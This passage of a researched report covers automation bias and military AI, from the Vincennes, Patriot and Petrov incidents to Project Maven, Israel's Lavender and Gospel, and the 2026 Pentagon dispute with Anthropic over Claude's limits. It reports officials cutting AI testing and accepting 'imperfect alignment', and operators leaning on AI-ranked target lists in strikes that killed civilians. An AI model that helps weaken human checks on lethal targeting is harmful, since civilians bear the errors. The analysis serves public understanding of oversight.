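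David Carlson, the commander of a nearby frigate, saw the aircraft climbing and correctly judged it to be an airliner. He said nothing because he assumed that Aegis gave the *Vincennes* a better picture than his own. The *Vincennes* crew had trusted each other over Aegis, which was correct. Rogers had also created some of the time pressure. Cox writes that he had chased the gunboats into Iranian waters against standing orders.

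### The Patriot shootdowns

In the Patriot cases, the crews believed incorrect computer classifications. The US Army used its Patriot system mainly to shoot down ballistic missiles during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew thought the missile was coming for them and had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

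Caplin (2004), the minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said that the accident had no single cause. The Tornado's IFF had failed, probably because it lost power, although it appeared to the aircraft's crew to be working normally (FlightGlobal, 2004). The Patriot battery was operating alone, without its full communications equipment. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* also criticised Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, which covered types from around the world and not just those that Iraq might have. The Army had trained the Patriot crew to fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it.

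On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. This time the computer had indicated a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers made ready, and the crew believed that they would still decide whether to fire. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

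The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot's design did not suit the war in Iraq. Automatic operation makes sense against a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriots engaged only nine enemy missiles. If a system recognised every missile but misidentified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine true ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. If it misidentified one sortie in 1,000, more than 80 percent of its alarms would be false, even though it would be right about 99.9 percent of friendly sorties.

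### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new satellite system warned a bunker south of Moscow that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was in command, had less than ten minutes to assess the warning, and more than 30 computer checks had confirmed it, according to the South China Morning Post's *No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world*. The checks could not reveal that the sensors had probably mistaken sunlight for rocket exhaust. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, calculated that the satellite, a missile field in Montana and the sun had lined up at that moment, so high clouds could have reflected sunlight towards the satellite.

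Petrov decided that the alarm was false because he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that he distrusted the satellites and that ground radar showed nothing unusual. He was an engineer who had worked on the system and knew how new it was. But like the *Vincennes* crew, he also judged the data by the kind of attack he had learned to expect, and the same reasoning would have misled him if the United States had begun with a small strike.

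Petrov could not launch missiles himself, and it is unclear who could have ordered a launch that night. His superiors might also have waited for the ground radars, so it is uncertain how close the alarm came to causing a war. Forden and colleagues think the satellites may have sent their warning to the General Staff automatically. In that case, Petrov's judgement mattered because he could tell his superiors why they should disbelieve the warning.

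He later said that investigators had tried to blame him rather than admit that the hardware had been rushed into service. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that American Navy leaders had similarly feared for the reputation of their Aegis system in 1988. A finding of human error can be accurate and still draw attention away from poor design. Crowe found that Aegis had not malfunctioned but recommended better displays.

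### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence. People may act on a false alarm, as the crew that shot down the Tornado did, or overlook a danger because the machine has not reported it. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of experience working with Army air defences, warned in *Patriot Wars* that giving operators the right to overrule an automatic system is not enough. People are bad at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right, and they need long practice to recognise the rare case when it is wrong.

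Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who has worked on autonomous-weapons policy at the Pentagon, and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They studied 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. Many then received advice, supposedly from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answers. Horowitz and Kahn measured how often people switched and compared this with participants' knowledge of AI.

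People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and this effect levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that a short training course could make operators worse by replacing their caution with unearned confidence. The difficulty of the task and how the AI system was described also affected the results.

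The participants were members of the public who faced no danger and could not kill anyone by mistake, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often a trained crew would make such errors. But its main finding fits the historical cases. Petrov knew his system well enough to doubt it, while the Patriot crews knew how to operate theirs but not enough about how it failed.

### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will eventually have serious accidents however careful their operators are. These technologies have parts that interact in ways nobody foresaw, which he called interactive complexity. They are also "tightly coupled", meaning one failure leads to the next before people can work out what is happening. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the design of the system, not because they happen often.

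Flight 655 fits this description well. A late departure, a stray IFF signal and a jammed gun were each harmless alone, and no designer would have tested them together. The ship's crew had only minutes to work out what was happening.

The political scientist Scott Sagan applied Perrow's idea to American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and compared it with the more hopeful theory that organisations can run dangerous technologies almost without accidents if they train constantly and have backups for everything important. Sagan found a long series of near misses, including some that safety measures had caused. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm connected to other bases. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring sounded the alarm for war instead, and pilots prepared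 to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

Perrow's theory is hard to test because he gave no exact measure of complexity or coupling. Defenders of the hopeful view can also point out that no nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident. Backups do sometimes work, and they help most when they do not share the weakness of the first safeguard. After 1983 the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that watched the American missile fields from a different angle, so that sunlight could not cause false alarms from both angles at once.

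### Flash war

In each of these cases a person could still have stopped the attack, at least in principle, and there was no automated opponent. Scharre is concerned about a "flash war", in which opposing automated systems react to each other faster than people can intervene. One side's drone might mistakenly detect an attack and fire, the other side's systems would fire back, and the exchange could spread before either government knew why it had begun.

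He takes the idea from the stock market. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an automated program began selling futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion, at a pace based on trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, about 9 percent, mostly within minutes. The Chicago exchange's computers then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover. The exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices.

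No authority could make two armies pause for five seconds, and nobody can undo a missile strike. But the comparison with automated trading has limits, because trading programs all operate in one market and can act thousands of times a second, whereas aircraft and missiles take time to arrive and eventually run out. A government can also automate its defences and still leave the decision to widen a war to people.

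No flash war has happened. The closest event in the 2003 campaign was a third Patriot incident, in which an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. Nobody was hurt, and the incident did not escalate because both sides belonged to the same coalition. A flash war is plausible in cyber operations and with drone swarms at close range, where exchanges could take seconds. It is less plausible with nuclear weapons, unless a government automates the decision to launch.

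### Where automation has helped

Automated defences have also saved many lives. The Defense Science Board judged that Patriots destroyed eight of the nine Iraqi missiles they engaged in 2003 and probably the ninth, and no one in the coalition died from those missiles. Early claims for such systems deserve some caution, because analysts concluded after the 1991 Gulf War that Patriot might have missed every Scud missile it aimed at, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. The evidence for 2003 is better because other sensors observed eight of the engagements.

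Holding fire can also be deadly. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The ship had Phalanx, an automatic gun for shooting down missiles at close range, but the crew had left it on standby. Rogers had the *Stark* in mind when he decided to fire on Flight 655. In January 2024 another American ship used Phalanx to destroy a missile about a mile away over the Red Sea. At that range, the crew would have had only seconds to aim a gun themselves.

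People also make similar mistakes when automation plays little part. Less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm, a Soviet fighter pilot shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing 269 people. His commanders took it for an American spy plane. In 1994 two American fighter pilots flew past two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them by eye for Iraqi helicopters, and shot them down, killing 26 people. A ban on automated targeting would not have prevented either attack.

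The armed forces learned from their mistakes. After 1988 the US Navy paid for years of research into how crews make decisions under stress. After 2003 the Army changed Patriot's software, hardware and procedures, and the Defense Science Board called for operators to have more control. The United States and its allies later replaced Mode IV, the IFF system that had performed badly in Iraq. These changes did not end mistaken shootdowns. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both crew members survived.

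### From written rules to learned ones

All these systems followed rules that engineers had written. A Patriot computer compared a target's speed, height and course with fixed criteria, and investigators could later read those criteria and see why a Tornado had met them. Investigators could also trace ordinary programming errors. Ding (2024) cites the Patriot failure at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991, when a Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. Government investigators found that a tiny rounding error in the system's clock had grown as the system ran for 100 hours, until the radar searched for the missile in the wrong place.

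A machine learning system learns its criteria from examples. It can use many more clues than a programmer could write into rules, and with enough recordings of airliners and fighters it might well have recognised Flight 655 as an airliner. Machine learning could therefore reduce the most common mistakes, which occur in familiar conditions with plenty of data.

Neural networks are likely to make rare mistakes harder to prevent. Nobody can read a neural network's criteria as investigators read Patriot's, and retraining it to correct one error may introduce others. Operators would also struggle more to gain the kind of knowledge that helped Petrov, especially if the developer kept updating the model. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that such weaknesses are design problems, because the conditions for human oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is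 in service. The advocacy group wants the Pentagon to certify systems before it awards a contract, on top of the testing that American rules already require.

Certification works best where testers can reproduce the conditions a system will face. They can fly thousands of aircraft past an air-defence radar, but they have no recordings of a real nuclear attack. Developers would have to use simulations to train an AI that interprets missile warnings or a language model that advises leaders in a crisis, and the system might face a real case only once.

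## Project Maven, from drone video to targeting in war

Project Maven brought machine learning into American targeting. It began in 2017 as a way to label objects in drone video, and by 2026 American commanders were using its software to plan thousands of strikes on Iran.

### Labelling drone video

American drones over Iraq and Syria recorded far more video than analysts could watch. On 26 April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, created a small team to help. In his memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), he told the team to "augment or automate" the processing of drone video for the campaign against Islamic State. Breaking Defense (2017) wrote that the project's AI did not have "its finger on the launch button".

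The team began with 38 classes of object, according to the Department of Defense. People marked these objects in many images to train the software. A week after combat trials began, the software could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy (Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*). That accuracy is useful to an analyst who checks every label, but far too low for a weapon that acts on the labels without human review.

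Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel in charge, wanted Project Maven to do more than help analysts. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a CSET study (Probasco, 2024), reports that he had already written about connecting intelligence more closely with operations. Cukor found a partner in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which wanted to use AI to direct artillery and other weapons. The move from analysis to targeting was therefore deliberate, and it diverted money from what the intelligence agencies had planned.

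### Google's withdrawal and its weapons pledge

Google joined the project in 2017 as a subcontractor, supplying machine learning software and helping to adapt it to drone images. It told employees the contract was worth $9 million, but internal emails that journalists later obtained showed that executives hoped for far more.

The work became public in March 2018. About 4,000 employees signed a letter saying that "Google should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. Managers said the software was for "non-offensive" use and would not launch weapons. The employees replied in their letter that once the military had the technology, it could easily use it to help launch them. In June, Google announced that it would let the contract expire in 2019.

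Days later the company published principles for its use of AI. It promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms, but said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. In 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion.

Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. The new principles include commitments to human oversight and international law, but do not rule out any specific use. Google has since agreed to supply models for classified networks, despite some employees' objections. Its leaders' explanation suggests that a company may loosen its rules if it believes it is in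 a race, though Google also had commercial reasons to want military customers.

### Palantir takes over

Palantir became Maven's main industrial partner soon after Google left. Changing suppliers was relatively easy because another contractor, ECS Federal, managed the work and could add or drop companies quickly. Probasco counts at least 21 software and AI firms that took part, and the Pentagon sometimes gave several of them the same task to see which did it best.

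In 2022 the Biden administration divided the programme, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images and maps, took over the computer-vision models, and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for Palantir's software. A five-year contract in May 2024 extended that software, the Maven Smart System, to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American operations (Albon 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*).

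A year later, more than 20,000 people reportedly used the system. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made it a permanent item in the defence budget and ordered the Chief Digital and AI Office to take charge of it.

### From sensor data to a strike

The Maven Smart System combines information from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted communications and documents on one map. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. CSIS describes how a user can go from detecting a target to attacking it:

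1. A computer-vision model finds a possible target in an image and draws a yellow box around it.
2. A person checks the label and selects the target.
3. The software compares the available aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and ranks them.
4. The user chooses one and orders the attack.
5. The user watches the result through the same system.

Preparing for a large air campaign takes longer. Intelligence staff first build a database of thousands of possible targets and a list of places forces must not strike, such as schools. Specialists then match weapons to targets, lawyers advise the commander, and planners turn the result into orders, as Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) explains. Pentagon policy requires a person to select every target, but that person may rely on a database entry someone else made years earlier.

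Maven later gained language models through a part of Palantir's software that connects them to military data. Users can ask about the battlefield in ordinary English, have documents summarised and request possible courses of action. According to a former technology chief of Maven at the NGA, the models can also look for patterns among thousands of computer-vision detections. Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model on classified networks and supplied these functions until 2026.

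A language model's errors are harder to see than a computer vision system's. An analyst can look inside the yellow box and decide whether it contains a truck. To check a summary of fifty intelligence reports, the analyst has to read the reports, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known evidence of Maven's efficiency comes from the 18th Airborne Corps, which developed the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco and her colleagues interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one exercise. They report that about 20 people using Maven performed as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

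The study doesn't include the measurements behind this comparison, and Probasco withheld technical details because the system was in use. The 2003 cell was fighting a war, while the corps fired at practice targets. Probasco set out to explain how the Army had developed the software, not to test whether it made targeting more accurate. Her findings are good evidence of a large saving in labour but provide little information about mistakes.

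Army leaders hoped that units could eventually make 1,000 decisions an hour to attack or dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people did this, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. But the exercises offer some reassurance about automation bias. Soldiers noticed when changing weather made the algorithms less accurate and asked the developers to improve them, and operators sometimes switched off algorithms that were performing badly.

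### Early strikes in Syria and Somalia

American forces were using Maven in combat well before Palantir's system became widespread. During the raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in October 2019, the software detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and severed the arm of a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. Maven seems to have found a real vehicle, but the detection could not establish who was inside. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) takes its account of the software's role from the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026).

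Shabibi also used records from Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, to compare the two years before Maven reached Somalia in December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises these records.

| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
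| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths rose mostly because there were more strikes, though the average strike also became deadlier. President Trump had loosened the rules for attacks in Somalia shortly before Maven arrived, which could explain both changes. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi accepts that this makes it nearly impossible to isolate the software's effect. The figures don't support the claim that Maven protected civilians, but they also don't show that it caused more civilian deaths.

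### Venezuela and Iran

American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Several news organisations reported that the forces had used Claude, probably through Palantir's software. The reports rest on unnamed sources and don't establish what the model did. It may have helped plan the raid, or only summarised intelligence.

The evidence is much better for Iran. The United States and Israel began their attack on 28 February, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. After 38 days, the White House put the total at more than 13,000. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials have said Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose the weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, publicly confirmed the use of "advanced AI tools" and said that people made the final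 decisions.

Claude's role is less certain. The Washington Post's sources said that Maven and Claude together suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance (Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026)). *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Defense One argues that Claude was an optional interface and that other parts of Maven, most of them older than any language model, generated the recommendations.

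These accounts are partly compatible. Computer vision and military databases could have supplied the candidates, while Claude sorted and described them. Even then, Claude would have had some influence, because a hurried commander is likely to look first at the targets near the top of a list. The Post's sources spoke only of hundreds of suggested targets. Some later articles credit Claude with suggesting about 1,000 on the first day, but that is the number American forces struck.

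The fast start did not bring a quick victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly run out of designated targets, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success.

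### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American Tomahawk missiles hit a girls' school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Early reports put the death toll between 165 and 175. O'Connor puts it at 156, including 120 children. The Pentagon has not published the findings of its inquiry, so the explanation for the strike comes mostly from anonymous officials.

They agree that the target database was out of date. The building had once been part of a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but a wall had separated it from the rest for about a decade. An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

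Officials disagree about how much AI contributed to the strike. In March, sources told Semafor and other outlets that people had made the mistake (Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). In September, officials familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence (Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*). They also blamed the order for an overwhelming first assault, which left less time for checks, and cuts to civilian protection teams. Nobody from those teams had reviewed the site (Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*).

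Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had failed. Both accounts could be true. People failed to correct the database, and others then trusted the software to perform a check it had not been designed for. The *Vincennes* crew had accurate data on Flight 655 but trusted their colleagues instead, while at Minab the data was wrong and the system presented it quickly to people who had little time to question it.

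No published evidence shows that an AI chose the school by itself or that Claude had any part in the strike. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know whether the military had used the model there. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was indiscriminate and a war crime. The White House dismissed the UN body behind the mission.

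Palantir has since added tools that look for inconsistent intelligence and for reasons to reject a target. A person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found anomalies. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian casualties, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for such features, so they don't get them. AI could plausibly make targeting safer, but before Minab the Pentagon measured success mainly by speed.

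Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that planning a day of 1,000 strikes once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours (Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). With 40-hour weeks, the older method allowed four hours of work for each strike, and the new one allows about 14 seconds. Sankar has an interest in impressive figures, and other people may check the targets before or after this stage. The safety of the method depends on those checks, because nobody could examine the history of a building in 14 seconds.

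### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Israel's military used AI to produce targets in Gaza on a large scale before the United States did so in Iran. An Israeli system called the Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack. In November 2023 the Israeli military said the system helped it produce targets "at a fast pace". Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had said that a similar system generated 100 targets a day during the fighting of 2021, whereas analysts had previously produced about 50 a year in Gaza.

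Lavender is more controversial because it flags people. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had scored Gaza's residents by how likely they were to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and at one point had marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. An internal check had found an error rate of about 10 percent. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. They also said that in the first weeks commanders allowed up to 15 or 20 civilians to be killed for each junior militant.

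The military answered that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said that analysts must independently verify each target and that commanders assess the expected harm to civilians case by case. It denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

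The two sides agree that a computer system gathered information on suspected militants and that people approved the attacks. They disagree about whether the system identified suspects and how carefully people checked them. The military's denial that the system identified suspects is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of AI at Israel's signals intelligence unit, who said that machine learning had helped to find new members of Hamas units in 2021. He too said that people made the decisions. Outsiders have to judge the quality of the checks from the testimony of six anonymous officers and the military's conflicting description of its rules. The officers' accounts are detailed and support each other, but without the military's records nobody can tell how typical the practices they describe were.

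If the officers are right, commanders chose to accept a known error rate and a very short review, and the software let them apply that choice to thousands of people. A requirement for human approval would not have prevented this.

### Withdrawal and automation

Google's withdrawal did not visibly slow Maven. Other companies continued the work, American forces were using the software in Syria and Somalia within months of its creation, and the programme grew from a small team into a system with tens of thousands of users. The withdrawal may have delayed the Pentagon's work or reduced its quality in ways outsiders can't measure. The protest had a clearer effect on Google, whose pledge lasted almost seven years.

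Removing Claude was harder. The day before the Iran war began, the administration gave the Pentagon six months to stop using it, after a dispute over Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon missed that deadline and announced only in October that it had finished. People who knew of the work told the BBC that Claude had still been supporting operations against Iran shortly before then (TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*). Sankar said that models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia had replaced it without affecting operations. A company can therefore cause real inconvenience while it is the only supplier on a classified network, but the Pentagon now has several suppliers.

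The employees who doubted Google's assurances in 2018 were right about where the technology was going. Maven first labelled objects for analysts, then helped soldiers choose targets and weapons, and by 2026 was ranking targets for a major war. It is still not an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, because a person selects the target and orders the strike. But the software now does most of the preparation for that decision, and commanders can further shorten the human part of the process without changing Maven's legal status.

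## The Pentagon's contracts with frontier AI companies and the dispute with Anthropic

Some companies whose models run in Maven also signed contracts directly with the Pentagon. In early 2026 one of them, Anthropic, refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for every lawful purpose, and the Pentagon excluded the company as a national security risk. The dispute is the clearest test so far of whether a developer can keep limits that a military customer wants removed.

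### What four companies agreed to build in 2025

On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It wanted the companies to develop AI agents, according to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025).

The companies had to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The papers Biddle obtained cover uses such as automated decision-making and military intelligence. The prototypes became the basis of tools now running on classified networks. Built In's *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* reports that Anthropic said it would look for the tasks where AI could help most and build working prototypes with Pentagon data. Anthropic also promised to anticipate how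 enemies might use AI and to share its technical findings.

The contracts support the claim that military demand changes what developers build, although the redactions make it hard to tell how much. By September 2026 Biddle had obtained only one contract for work on a classified network, OpenAI's.

The Pentagon had used Claude Gov since March 2025, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Claude Gov was a set of models that Anthropic had adapted for national-security customers, with fewer restrictions than the public version. Users could analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations with it. Anthropic's terms still ruled out two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

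Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two exclusions and relied on the Pentagon to keep its promise to observe them. Once the Pentagon had installed a model, Anthropic could not see users' prompts, change the model or switch it off. Pentagon officials gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and recorded no supply-chain risk before March 2026, which suggests that they saw no danger in the arrangement.

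### GenAI.mil and the January 2026 strategy

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a department-wide platform for commercial AI models (DefenseScoop (2026)). Google's Gemini was the first model on it. The Pentagon had been talking to Anthropic since the autumn about adding Claude, and it told the company to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two exclusions.

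Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended this demand to every supplier on 9 January 2026. In a new AI strategy, he ordered officials to put an any-lawful-use clause into all contracts for AI services. He also told them to use models "free from usage policy constraints" (quoted by Techdirt) and to make new commercial models available within 30 days of public release.

Hegseth listed testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials should remove. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment". He may have meant AI that departs from its developers' intentions, or officials who don't all agree. Either way, he was telling his staff to accept fewer checks to move faster, which is direct evidence that haste shortens testing.

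An any-lawful-use clause leaves Congress, the courts and the government's lawyers to decide what the military may do. But American law has few rules written for AI in weapons or surveillance, so many of the remaining limits are Pentagon policies, which a defense secretary can change.

### The ultimatum of February 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged emails and draft contract terms from December to early March. Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake would be. He also argued that AI made forms of surveillance possible that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing laws. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found Anthropic's limits on these uses unacceptable.

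Two incidents made Pentagon officials less willing to rely on Anthropic. Michael later testified that Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception to either exclusion. Then an Anthropic executive asked a software contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identify the operation as the capture of Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Michael took the question as a challenge to the operation. The court record doesn't show what the executive was worried about, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

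Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon had other suppliers, which would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This legal finding lets an agency exclude a supplier's products from its systems and contracts. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without its restrictions. It is hard to see how he could have justified both threats, since he would have had to argue that Claude was too dangerous to use and also that the Pentagon could not do without it.

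Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media. He also said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even for civilian work.

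On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The company received the notices the next day. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach an agreement, and the Pentagon's chief information officer told its departments to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reported that on 3 June the Pentagon reviewed and reaffirmed the designation.

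### OpenAI's terms and the replacement suppliers

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic (Huamani 2026, in *Judge*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company shared Anthropic's concerns about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI then published extracts from the contract, which allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", with some limits.

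OpenAI's limit on weapons bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This is much narrower than Anthropic's exclusion, because Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons that meet its requirements. OpenAI's wording might let one of its models direct such a weapon, which Anthropic's would forbid.

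OpenAI's original contract terms on surveillance relied mainly on existing law. Critics pointed out that American agencies can lawfully buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers, often without a warrant. An AI model could combine such records into profiles of millions of people. A few days later, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement to use its models.

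| Possible use | Anthropic's exclusions | OpenAI's revised terms | An any-lawful-use clause alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing intelligence on foreign forces | Allowed | Allowed, except by agencies such as the NSA | Allowed |
| Profiling millions of Americans from purchased data | Forbidden | Forbidden if intentional | Allowed if the law permits it |
| Handling Americans' messages collected by chance during foreign spying | Depends on what counts as "mass" surveillance | Probably allowed within surveillance law | Allowed within surveillance law |
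| Selecting and attacking targets without a person's approval | Forbidden | Forbidden only where law or policy requires human control | Allowed unless the law forbids it |

OpenAI argued that its contract protected people better than Anthropic's because, in addition to the contract's wording, OpenAI would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its own safety filters and involve staff with security clearances. Running the models only in the cloud does make some autonomous weapons impractical, because a drone that has lost its connection cannot use a model in a distant data centre. But a cloud model could still choose targets and send them to weapons that remained connected. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon could not loosen the limits by rewriting its rules, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing. In a leaked memo to Anthropic's staff, Amodei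 called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater".

In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their systems on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) lists SpaceX (which had merged with xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Google's terms reportedly describe its models as not intended for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. They also reportedly give Google no right to veto the government's lawful decisions, so the language on surveillance and weapons is closer to a statement of purpose than a limit.

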